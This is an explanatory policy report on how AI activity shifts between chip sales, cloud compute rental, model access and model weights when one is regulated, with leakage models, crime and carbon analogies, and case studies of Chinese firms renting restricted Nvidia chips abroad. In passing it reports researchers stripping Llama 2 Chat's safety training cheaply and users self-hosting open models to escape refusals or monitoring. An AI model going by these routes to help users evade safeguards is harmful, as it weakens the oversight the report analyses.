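# How AI activity moves between chips, cloud computing and model access when one of them is regulated

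## What are the layers of AI oversight, and what counts as activity moving between them?

An AI system such as a chatbot reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. A chip company sells processors, a data center operator installs them and rents out their computing power, a developer uses that power to train a model, and customers either use the model over the internet or download a copy. Governments and companies can set rules at four points in this chain, called governance layers: chip sales, compute access (the renting out of computing power), model access, and model weights (the trained model as a file).

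When a rule closes one layer or makes it more expensive, activity can move to another layer, which is called displacement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese firms have since rented such chips in data centers abroad. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who introduced a bill on American cloud companies in June 2026, complained that adversaries could dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A rule that displaces activity has not necessarily failed, since the new layer may be more expensive, slower or easier to monitor.

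### From the chip to the user

Take a company that trains a language model on American chips in a foreign data center and then offers the model to the public.

The first layer is chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments find this layer attractive because hardware is physical, so a seller can withhold it, and because a small number of firms dominate several key steps in making it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and share. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. A seller of the most powerful chips may need an export license, which is government permission for a transaction. BIS can require one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with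 it. BIS can also change how readily it grants licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

These obligations continue after a chip leaves the United States. A license may also be needed for a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a country, and a change of use alone can count as a transfer. Buyers are also subject to a headquarters test, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces to November 2023. It covers any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the buyer receives the chips elsewhere.

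Once the chips are running, the data center's operator controls them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes cloud computing as a way for customers to rent the computing power of chips over the internet from anywhere in the world, without physical access to the hardware. Using chips this way is called remote access. The operator can turn a customer away, limit how much the customer rents, or cut off the service. It also has much of the information a regulator would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists billing and operating records that show which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and how the operator had networked them. A rule at this layer can therefore forbid service to certain customers or above a certain amount, and can require the operator to find out who the customer is and who owns it (a know-your-customer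 check).

The developer uses the rented computing power to train a model. Training is a long computation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the model does its tasks well. It is not a separate layer, because a rule on training has to apply to either the supplier of the computing power or the developer. The European Union's AI Act applies to the developer, with extra duties for general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. Ansari points out that EU regulators depend on figures that developers report themselves.

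Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can keep private (a closed model) or publish (an open-weight model). Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. A rule at this layer can forbid publishing weights or sending unpublished weights abroad. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed a US export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the rule's formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the export classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A rule on weights has to act before publication, because afterwards copies are widespread and no single supplier can refuse access.

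Most users never handle the weights. They reach a closed model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. The developer's usage policies set who may use the model and for what, and the developer can enforce them by blocking a request, closing an account or declining to serve a country. A government can order the developer to do any of these things, but private companies make many of the rules at this layer.

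Model access and compute access both involve using somebody else's chips, but they differ in what the customer decides. Someone who rents computing power chooses the program that runs on it, and can train a new model or run a downloaded one. An API customer chooses only what to send to a model the developer has already picked.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export law developed around things that cross borders. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) starts with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Sending controlled technical documents abroad counts as an export, and so does releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But some controlled item has to pass to someone. When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia while the customer sends in data and gets results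 back.

In January 2009, BIS replied to an inquiry about cloud computing and its forerunner, grid computing. Providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations, BIS (2009) wrote, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign user takes the resulting data abroad, BIS reasoned, the provider is ordinarily not the exporter, because the user gets the main benefit of the transfer. The user cannot be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. Nobody had asked BIS about trained models, but a model's weights are also data produced by computation. On this reasoning, a foreign firm could apparently train a model on an American server and take it home without anyone having become an exporter.

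The exemption had limits. A provider that sent controlled software or nonpublic instructions to a customer was exporting them. A provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that it would. Treasury sanctions could apply separately. None of these limits would have applied to an ordinary company training a commercial model.

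Five years later, BIS applied the same reasoning to software. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it found that no software is exported when a foreign user runs a program on a US server without downloading it. Wise (2026) notes that cloud companies built their compliance departments on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

BIS had some power over data centers abroad. It could have attached conditions about remote use to the licenses under which foreign operators received American chips, but according to Tan it had not historically done so. It had much less power over data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating in the country is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would address both by adding remote access to the list of things BIS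 may regulate, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Meanwhile, BIS acted by regulating the chips themselves. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers them to get a license first if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), interprets this change as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

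The November rule is legally a condition on chip exports, but it makes renting harder. For questions of displacement, a rule belongs to the layer where it makes activity harder.

### What displacement is, and four things it is not

Activity counts as displaced only if an actor was doing something at one layer, or was about to, and a rule made it costlier or impossible. The same actor must then have pursued the same end at a different layer more than it would have without the rule. The end matters more than the means, because bought and rented chips are different goods with different prices, but either will train a model.

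Activity usually moves to the second layer because no equivalent rule applies there, so displacement is often lawful. In May 2026, Tan described Chinese firms' cloud rentals as perfectly legal under US law at the time.

Breaking a rule is different from moving between layers. A buyer who obtains restricted chips through a front company has violated the chip rule but stayed at the chip layer. If the chips left the United States lawfully and then passed to a forbidden buyer, this is called diversion. Rule-breaking and movement between layers call for different remedies. Inspections and penalties can reduce diversion, but they do nothing about the lawful rental of cloud computing.

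Activity can also move within a layer. Tan expects that if Washington closed only foreign data centers to Chinese firms, those firms would consider renting from data centers in the United States, which belong to the same layer. Ansari sees a similar weakness in know-your-customer checks, since a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several others. A Chinese company that replaces American chips with Chinese ones also stays within one layer. In each case, the rule doesn't cover all of its own layer.

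Some activity stops altogether, as when a firm abandons a training run or trains a smaller model than it had planned. Many rules aim for this outcome, which is easy to miss because an abandoned project leaves no record at the other layers.

Displacement is hardest to separate from growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose a firm rents 1,000 chips when a rule stops it from buying any, and 3,000 a year later. If it would have rented 2,500 by then without the rule, only 500 of the 2,000-chip increase is displacement. The 2,500 can only be estimated, and the leakage rate, which compares the rise on other routes with the fall on the regulated one, is only as accurate as that estimate. Because cloud computing for AI is growing so fast, a rise in rentals after a chip rule is weak evidence of displacement by itself.

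### Three test cases

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips remotely, through a data center in Indonesia. Tan treats this as a standard example of the cloud loophole. The US controls restrict chip sales, and INF Tech was renting at the compute layer. But start-ups everywhere rent because it takes less capital, so without the controls INF Tech might well have rented the same chips from a cloud company inside China. For INF Tech, the rule may have changed only the country it rented in. For Chinese companies as a group, it replaced buying chips with renting them, since the Chinese cloud company that would have bought the chips could not. The controls are aimed at the group, so it is the better unit for measuring displacement. By that measure, the rental counts as displacement to the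 extent that it exceeds the foreign renting that would have happened anyway.

A firm that wants chips and smuggles them because a rule forbids the sale commits a breach within one layer, however many it smuggles. If the firm had been content to rent computing power and turned to smuggled chips only after its cloud provider had to refuse it, its activity would have moved from compute access to chip sales. That would be both displacement and a violation.

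The last case is a user whom an AI service refuses, either because the request breaks its usage policy or because it does not operate in the user's country. The user then downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. This counts as displacement from model access to model weights if the refusal caused the switch. It does not count if the user already preferred to run models privately, and a user who opens an account with a rival service has stayed within the model access layer. If the downloaded model is weaker than the one behind the API, the user has recovered only part of the lost capability. The user also still needs hardware to run the model, so rules on chips or rented computing power can matter even when model providers can no longer refuse the user.

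Three routes account for most of the discussion of displacement in AI:

- Renting instead of buying: a firm that cannot obtain chips pays to use them in a data center that belongs to someone else.
- Buying instead of renting: a customer that faces identity checks or limits at cloud companies acquires chips and runs them itself.
- Self-hosting instead of using an API: a user whom a model's developer refuses, or watches too closely for the user's liking, runs an open-weight model on hardware that the user owns or rents.

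## When does closing one route reduce an activity, and when does it only reroute it?

A rule that closes one route to an AI capability stops only the users for whom every other route is too expensive, and the rest switch to another route. How many switch depends on how much the capability is worth to them and how much the other routes cost.

### A model of costs

The full cost of a route is the sum of its price, the cost of any delay, the cost of any loss of quality, and the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. For example, a route with a price of 9, a delay that costs 1, no loss of quality and a 5 percent chance of a fine of 40 has a full cost of 9 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 12. Each actor takes the route with the lowest full cost if that cost is less than the capability is worth to it, and otherwise goes without.

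The leakage rate is then:

leakage rate = rise in activity on other routes ÷ fall in activity on the regulated route

Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the rule. The share of the fall due to activity stopping altogether is 1 minus the leakage rate.

Suppose users obtain 100 units of computing power by route A, buying chips, at a full cost of 10 per unit. The government closes A. The next cheapest option is route B, renting chips abroad, at 12 per unit. Users give up 15 of the 100 units because those units are worth less than 12 to them. The other 85 move to B, so the leakage rate is 85 percent.

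Now the government closes B too. That leaves route C, using a larger number of weaker chips, at 25. If 50 of the 85 remaining units are worth less than 25 to their users, those 50 stop and the other 35 move to C.

| Rules in force | Units on A | Units on B | Units on C | Units stopped | Leakage from all rules so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A closed | 0 | 85 | 0 | 15 | 85% |
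| A and B closed | 0 | 0 | 35 | 65 | 35% |

Closing B, counted on its own, has a leakage rate of 35 ÷ 85, or 41 percent. It stops 50 units, while closing A stopped only 15. But nobody used B until A closed, so closing B alone would have stopped nothing, and it makes little sense to grade the two rules separately.

The activity that continues also costs more. A company with a fixed budget of 1,000 could buy 100 units of computing power at a cost of 10 each, but only 83 at 12 and 40 at 25. Total computing power would therefore fall even if every customer moved to the new route.

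A rule can also make A more expensive without closing it. If A's cost rises from 10 to 11 while B costs 12, nobody switches to B. Users who valued their units at less than 11 drop out, and leakage is zero. Once A costs more than 12, everyone who remains uses B, and tightening the rule on A further has no effect.

Real routes have limited capacity, and their costs change over time. Foreign data centers may have room for only 40 more units, so newcomers bid up the price and some users drop out, possibly including existing customers. High prices then attract investment, which may bring the cost back down over a few years. If C's cost fell from 25 to 12, all 85 of the units that had once moved to B would be back in use. Because leakage can change this much, an estimate of the leakage rate needs to state the date it applies to.

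### Which routes can stand in for each other

How well one route can replace another depends a good deal on what the actor is trying to do. Training a frontier model (one among the most capable), serving a model to the public and misusing a model on a small scale need different amounts of computing power, and the people doing them care about different parts of the cost.

In frontier training, scale is the main influence on whether closing one route reduces the activity. Sastry and colleagues say large runs need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power, which makes them fairly easy to detect. They estimated in early 2024 that a cloud customer would pay at least $100 million for 10²⁶ operations. Few suppliers can fill an order that large, so a developer who loses one route may not find enough capacity on another. But a developer with $100 million to spend can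 also pay for lawyers and engineers and cover the cost of delays, and the capability may be worth far more to it than the next route costs.

Sastry and colleagues expect such developers to turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips or the cloud in the short term. Over the longer term, developers can learn to use larger numbers of weaker chips, and their governments can pay for a supply chain with no American involvement. Leakage from a chip rule might therefore be low in the first year and much higher by the tenth.

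Serving users is easier to divide up because each request is a small job, so a company can spread the work over several data centers and mix old chips with new ones. Running a model of a given ability has also become much cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. With so many usable routes, closing one is unlikely to stop a service unless a modest rise in cost would wipe out its profit on each request.

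For small-scale misuse, computing power may hardly matter. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and a single chip. They concede that rules on computing power could not reliably cover hardware at that scale. Such a user does need secrecy and some technical skill. A cloud account with an identity check is a poor substitute for a computer at home, even at the same price, because the check raises the chance of a penalty. Someone who can't set up a model may find self-hosting harder than an expert would, although the download is free. Easier software removes that barrier without any change in the law.

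### Where the activity lands

The leakage rate measures how much activity survives a rule, but not whether that activity does more or less harm than before. In the example, suppose each unit on route A caused 1 unit of harm, for a total of 100. After A closes, 85 units are on B. If B's operators can halve the harm per unit by identifying dangerous customers and cutting them off, total harm falls to 42.5. If nobody watches B and harm per unit rises to 1.5, total harm rises to 127.5, so the rule increases harm even though it reduces activity by 15 percent.

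The rule breaks even when the harm from a unit on B, divided by the harm from a unit on A, equals 1 divided by the leakage rate. At 85 percent leakage, the rule backfires if a unit on B is more than about 18 percent more harmful than a unit on A. At 35 percent, a unit on B would have to be nearly three times as harmful for the rule to backfire.

When a firm switches from owning chips to renting them, its activity becomes easier to detect and stop, at least for a government with authority over the data center's operator. The opposite happens when a user leaves a developer's service to run a model at home.

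Gomes worries mostly about this second kind of move, and argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would push demand toward informal channels, foreign providers and illicit supply chains. As one remedy, Gomes considers subsidizing access to monitored cloud computing, which in terms of the model lowers the cost of a route that regulators can see. Gomes accepts that this would do little about people who want to avoid detection, but they may be a small part of the total.

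### Crime that moves and crime that stops

Criminologists have spent decades on a similar question. If police crowd one street corner, do offenders give up or go around the corner?

Hot spots policing concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime, such as a block or the surroundings of a bar. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 65 studies, 27 of them randomized trials. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 reported noteworthy reductions at the targeted places. The average effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

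For 40 of the tests, Braga and colleagues could also estimate the effect on crime nearby. Researchers had typically counted crime within a block or two of the targeted places and compared it with crime around places that got ordinary policing. In 29 of the 40, crime outcomes were better around the targeted places. The average effect was 0.086 standard deviations in the direction of less crime. Only a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia showed statistically significant displacement, and there crime fell more at the targeted places than it rose nearby.

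Criminologists call this spread of benefits diffusion, and it amounts to a negative leakage rate. It may happen because offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end, or because many crimes depend on an opportunity at a particular place and aren't worth a trip elsewhere. The pattern extends beyond policing. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a given situation. Displacement was the exception, and where it occurred, it was on average smaller than the gains.

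*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, an evidence review by the British security research center CREST, reports that 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found some, though the amount could be very small. Of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion, 30 found some. For AI, the types of displacement matter more than the count. Offenders changed location in 28 studies, while only a handful of studies recorded a change of method, target or type of crime. In one of these rare cases, port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. A company that rents chips because it can't buy them has changed its method, and CREST warns that researchers know far less about changes of that sort.

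The largest experiment in this literature also gives the most reason for doubt. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment run with the city of Bogotá, which randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to receive extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months, 756 segments got about 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The researchers also tracked nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 meters of those in the experiment.

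Their best estimate was that the program prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets while total reported crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2 percent. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the results appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2 or 3 percent. Taken at face value, the two figures imply about 900 extra crimes on other streets and a leakage rate of 900 percent. That rate is not credible, because the ratio becomes very unstable when the fall on the regulated route is small and uncertain.

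Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief with a lasting motive goes elsewhere, whereas a fight that police prevent in one place may not happen in another. They point to similar findings on Mexican drug traffickers, who shifted to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased.

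Braga and colleagues included the Bogotá trial in their review but criticized it because many of its streets were close together, so treating one could affect its neighbors. Blattman and colleagues had tried to deal with this by sorting comparison streets by their distance from treated ones. They also criticized the earlier studies, because the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots per treatment group, too few to detect a small increase in crime spread over many streets.

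AI companies are more like the thieves in Bogotá than the people who got into fights there, because their motive is sustained. A firm that has planned a training run for a year won't lose interest because one supplier turns it away. Its lawyers can also find out exactly where a rule stops, so it is less likely than a burglar to stay away from places that no rule covers. A rule could still reduce activity beyond its scope if suppliers, such as cloud companies, refuse lawful customers to be on the safe side. But the low displacement figures from street studies don't carry over to AI, because those studies mostly measure displacement within a block or two, and an AI company can move its work to another continent.

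### Carbon that crosses the border

Climate policy is a closer comparison in one respect, because the actors are companies and the leakage rate is a standard measure. Under an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and requires firms to hold permits for what they emit. If a steelmaker's costs rise and a foreign rival that doesn't need permits takes its orders, some of the emissions move abroad, which is called leakage.

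Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, gathered studies that simulate such policies and studies that measure what happened after governments adopted them. Across 25 simulation studies, the estimated leakage rate ran from −8 percent to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. The rate tended to be about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of global emissions that a policy covered. In one simulation they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's effort, which is the carbon equivalent of closing route B.

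Measurements after the fact are more mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade in goods and found no significant leakage. They also found none, on average, from companies moving emissions between their own subsidiaries, although this did happen in China's pilot schemes. Electricity trade between US states showed signs of leakage, which makes sense because customers can't tell one state's power from another's. The clearest effect was on investment, where firms steered new projects and subsidiaries away from regulated regions. In China's pilots this happened even though permits cost only about $5 per ton on average.

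Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) compared the emissions that countries produce with the emissions embodied in what they consume. If climate laws only pushed factories abroad, production emissions would fall and consumption emissions would not. Laws less than three years old did reduce production emissions more than consumption emissions, but older laws had a larger effect on consumption emissions. They found no evidence that domestic climate laws had increased international leakage over two decades, and in rich countries the long-run leakage rate may even be negative.

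These low figures are weak evidence of how much leakage a strict rule would cause. For years the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so many of the firms with most reason to leave hardly paid for their emissions. The investment result is probably the most relevant to AI. An existing steel plant stays where it is for decades, but AI companies keep adding and replacing chips, and they choose a location for every new data center.

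The comparison with carbon leakage is inexact in other ways too. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so climate economists only need to add up tons, while the importance of a unit of computing power depends on who uses it and who can switch it off. Carbon leakage also includes business that passes to a foreign rival, even if no regulated firm has moved, but an export control aimed at one country's firms may have succeeded if other countries' firms get the chips instead. A permit system lets any company keep emitting if it pays, whereas under a ban no one can lawfully use the regulated route at any price.

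### The missing comparison

The same sales records can be consistent with very different leakage rates, because nobody observes what would have happened without the rule. Suppose chip purchases fall from 100 units to 0 in the year after a ban, while rentals rise from 20 to 150. Assume also that purchases would have grown to 130 without the ban. If rentals would have reached 40 anyway, the ban caused 110 of them, and leakage is 110 ÷ 130, or 85 percent. If rentals would have reached 90 anyway, the ban caused only 60, and leakage is 46 percent.

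Police researchers get around this by comparing treated streets with untreated ones. A national chip control has only one treated country, and comparing it with an untreated country can mislead if activity moves from one to the other. Suppose an analyst compares chip sales to China with sales to a neighbor whose data centers rent to Chinese firms. If the rule cuts sales to China by 100 and the neighbor buys 85 more to serve the displaced customers, sales to China fall by 185 relative to sales to the neighbor. The analyst may conclude that the rule cut sales by 185, when the net fall was 15. Blattman and colleagues faced the same problem in Bogotá, but they could use streets more than 500 meters from any treated street as a comparison. Chips and cloud computing are sold in a world market, so it is hard to say which countries are far enough from the treated one to be unaffected by displacement.

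Stockpiling also distorts comparisons of purchases before and after a ban. Buyers who expect the ban buy early, which raises the "before" figure and would lower later purchases even if the ban never took effect.

Much of the evidence for displacement in AI lacks any comparison with what would have happened without the restriction. For example, Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some employees get around workplace bans. But we can't tell whether the bans cut use by 5 percent or by half without knowing how many employees would have used the tools if their employers had allowed them.

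Failing to find displacement is also weak evidence that none occurred. The criminologists Barr and Pease, whom Braga and colleagues quote, argued that if displacement were complete, some of it would fall outside the areas and crimes a study covered, or be too scattered to notice. They concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue". AI activity can scatter across more countries and kinds of supplier than street crime can.

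Asking the people involved can help show whether an activity was reduced or only rerouted. In Jersey City, researchers observed a drug market and a prostitution site during a police crackdown and interviewed arrested offenders, who confirmed that they had not moved into the surrounding streets. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a company's budgets, supplier quotes and canceled plans from before and after a rule, but a company that has found a way around the rule has little reason to share them.

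## How did Chinese firms come to rent the chips they could not buy?

Chinese firms were renting restricted chips within months of the first US controls, at first inside China. Large rentals abroad began in about 2024. By autumn 2026, the biggest known deals each covered thousands or tens of thousands of chips, mostly in Southeast Asia.

### Renting at home

In August 2022, Nvidia stopped selling its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to mainland China and Hong Kong on instructions from the US government, according to Caixin Global's *White House's squeeze on Nvidia chip exports is turning into a win* (2024). Broader US export controls followed in October. One of the first firms known to have got around them was iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company that the US had blacklisted in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghur Muslims. iFlytek could not buy A100s, but nobody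 needed a license to rent out cloud services, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*.

In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek was renting A100s from other companies. iFlytek employees called this expensive but workable and said that long-term use of a chip was practically the same as owning it, according to ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls*. AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai that had bought its chips before the ban, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, according to *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, another summary of the *Financial Times* report. A person close to iFlytek said that state-backed computing centers could also stock up on Nvidia chips and rent them to blacklisted firms.

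This was already a shift from chip sales to compute access, but much of the computing ran on chips that were in China before the ban. The supply held up surprisingly well, partly because smugglers added to it. In 2024 Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Chinese firms therefore had little reason to rent A100s abroad, but they turned to foreign data centers for newer chips.

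iFlytek went the other way. Caixin Global's *iFlytek to funnel 330 million from fundraiser into leasing domestic AI muscle* (2025) reports that it gave up Nvidia's chips for Chinese ones, and in 2025 it was raising money to lease computing power made in China.

### American clouds and their Chinese customers

In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle for use inside the United States. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other cloud companies. Alibaba and Tencent, which run large clouds, had talked to Nvidia about obtaining chips for data centers they would operate in the United States. The Information also found that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. Two smaller US cloud companies refused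 Chinese customers because renting to them seemed to go against the spirit of the controls, according to the trade publication DCD.

Two months later, Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents, in which public bodies say what they want to buy. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* names eleven state-linked organizations. Three wanted access to American models such as Claude, which belongs to the model access layer. The other eight wanted computing power, mostly in small amounts. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with A100s and H100s. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid 196,000 yuan for four months on a single server with eight A100s, or about $9.40 an hour. The one large request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 of these eight-chip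 servers, or 4,000 chips.

The buyers usually used Chinese middlemen, and several documents don't identify the cloud company that provided the service. Some of the chips may have been in China, so the documents are better evidence that Chinese buyers wanted the chips than that they rented them abroad. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*.

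Most of the documented deals are in third countries, although renting inside the United States was in theory safer for a Chinese firm because BIS had less power there. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within its own borders.

That explanation is plausible but inferred, and it fits some deals better than others. As Tan notes, US law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so a firm that rents from Oracle in Malaysia may have gained little protection from US surveillance. Supply could also explain part of the pattern. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Microsoft had leased the rare American sites suitable for very large data centers by early 2024, while developers in Southeast Asia could build such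 a center in under a year.

### The growth of Southeast Asia

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers site by site, estimated in June 2025 that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. ByteDance had a few sizable deals in the United States, notably in Northern Virginia, but the analysts found its growth in Southeast Asia more impressive. They credit it with turning Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the center of the world's second-largest AI data center hub. One of the main landlords there is DayOne, formerly the international arm of the developer GDS. Its largest customer is ByteDance, followed by Oracle. Many in the industry believe that Oracle rents most of its chips in the region to ByteDance, so ByteDance may also be the main user of the space Oracle leases from DayOne.

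Smaller companies went to Malaysia as well. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew there from Beijing in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives. Their employer, which the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The engineers carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Before leaving, they had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make abroad. They returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

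The company had first used this data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, the data center's operator asked the company to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

By November 2025 the largest Chinese developers were doing the same on a larger scale. Two people with direct knowledge told the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated.

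### How a deal works

The INF Tech rental in Indonesia is the easiest to follow, because the *Wall Street Journal* traced it from the factory to the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* sets out the chain:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California.
2. Aivres built them into 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, and sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company.
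3. Indosat installed the racks at its own site in Jakarta, where they were in place by October 2025.
4. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat to use them.

Aivres had found INF Tech as a client before Indosat committed to the purchase, so Indosat ran little risk of owning racks that nobody wanted.

No step broke the chip rules. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres within the United States, so that sale was not an export. The sale to Indosat was an export, but the buyer was Indonesian and the chips were for use in Indonesia. The headquarters test did not apply, because INF Tech received computing power rather than chips. Neither INF Tech nor Indosat was on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign organizations, and INF Tech said it did no military research. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal if BIS had enforced it.

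The seller, Aivres, may be the most vulnerable part of the arrangement. Its parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server company that Washington blacklisted in 2023, according to PC Gamer's article on a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked the sale of 2,300 Nvidia chips. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) mentions federal investigations of Aivres's exports but gives no outcome. In May 2025 the US government also warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from using their chips to train Chinese AI models. Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance.

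Tencent's reported deal in Japan has more layers. It is also better documented, because the cloud company, Datasection, is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and has to announce its large contracts. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced the first contract in July 2025, for 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Osaka at $135 million a year for three years, with an option for Datasection to extend by two. The second contract, in October, was for a data center in Sydney at $266 million a year. Over three years the two came to about $1.2 billion, the figure that later made headlines.

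Datasection has never named the customer, saying only that it is one of the world's largest cloud companies and that the contract runs through an intermediary, NowNaw Japan. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. How Tencent uses the chips isn't public, though Datasection (2025) advertised its first site as a place to train and run large models.

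Datasection owns the hardware. It agreed to buy 10,000 chips for Sydney from the manufacturer Inventec, and it houses them in a building that belongs to a property trust (Datasection, 2025). The same month, it switched the order from B200s to newer B300s, and the rent rose to $297 million a year plus a one-time setup fee of $74 million, according to its *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025).

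On these figures, three years' rent and the setup fee in Sydney come to about $96,500 per chip. W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that Datasection agreed in May 2026 to pay $325 million for servers with 5,080 B300s, or about $64,000 per chip. The customer therefore pays roughly 50 percent more than the price of the hardware and does not own the chips at the end. But the rent also covers electricity, space and staff, which an owner would have to pay for too, so the actual extra cost of renting is smaller.

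The contract value is a poor guide to how many chips are in use. Datasection disclosed in August 2026 that full-scale operation of its own sites in Japan, Australia and Thailand was behind schedule (*Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter*, 2026). Meanwhile, it had been supplying the customer with another, unnamed company's servers for an average of $33 million a month in early 2026, nearly as much as the two well-known contracts would bring in together. Datasection then withdrew from this arrangement in return for a fee from NowNaw.

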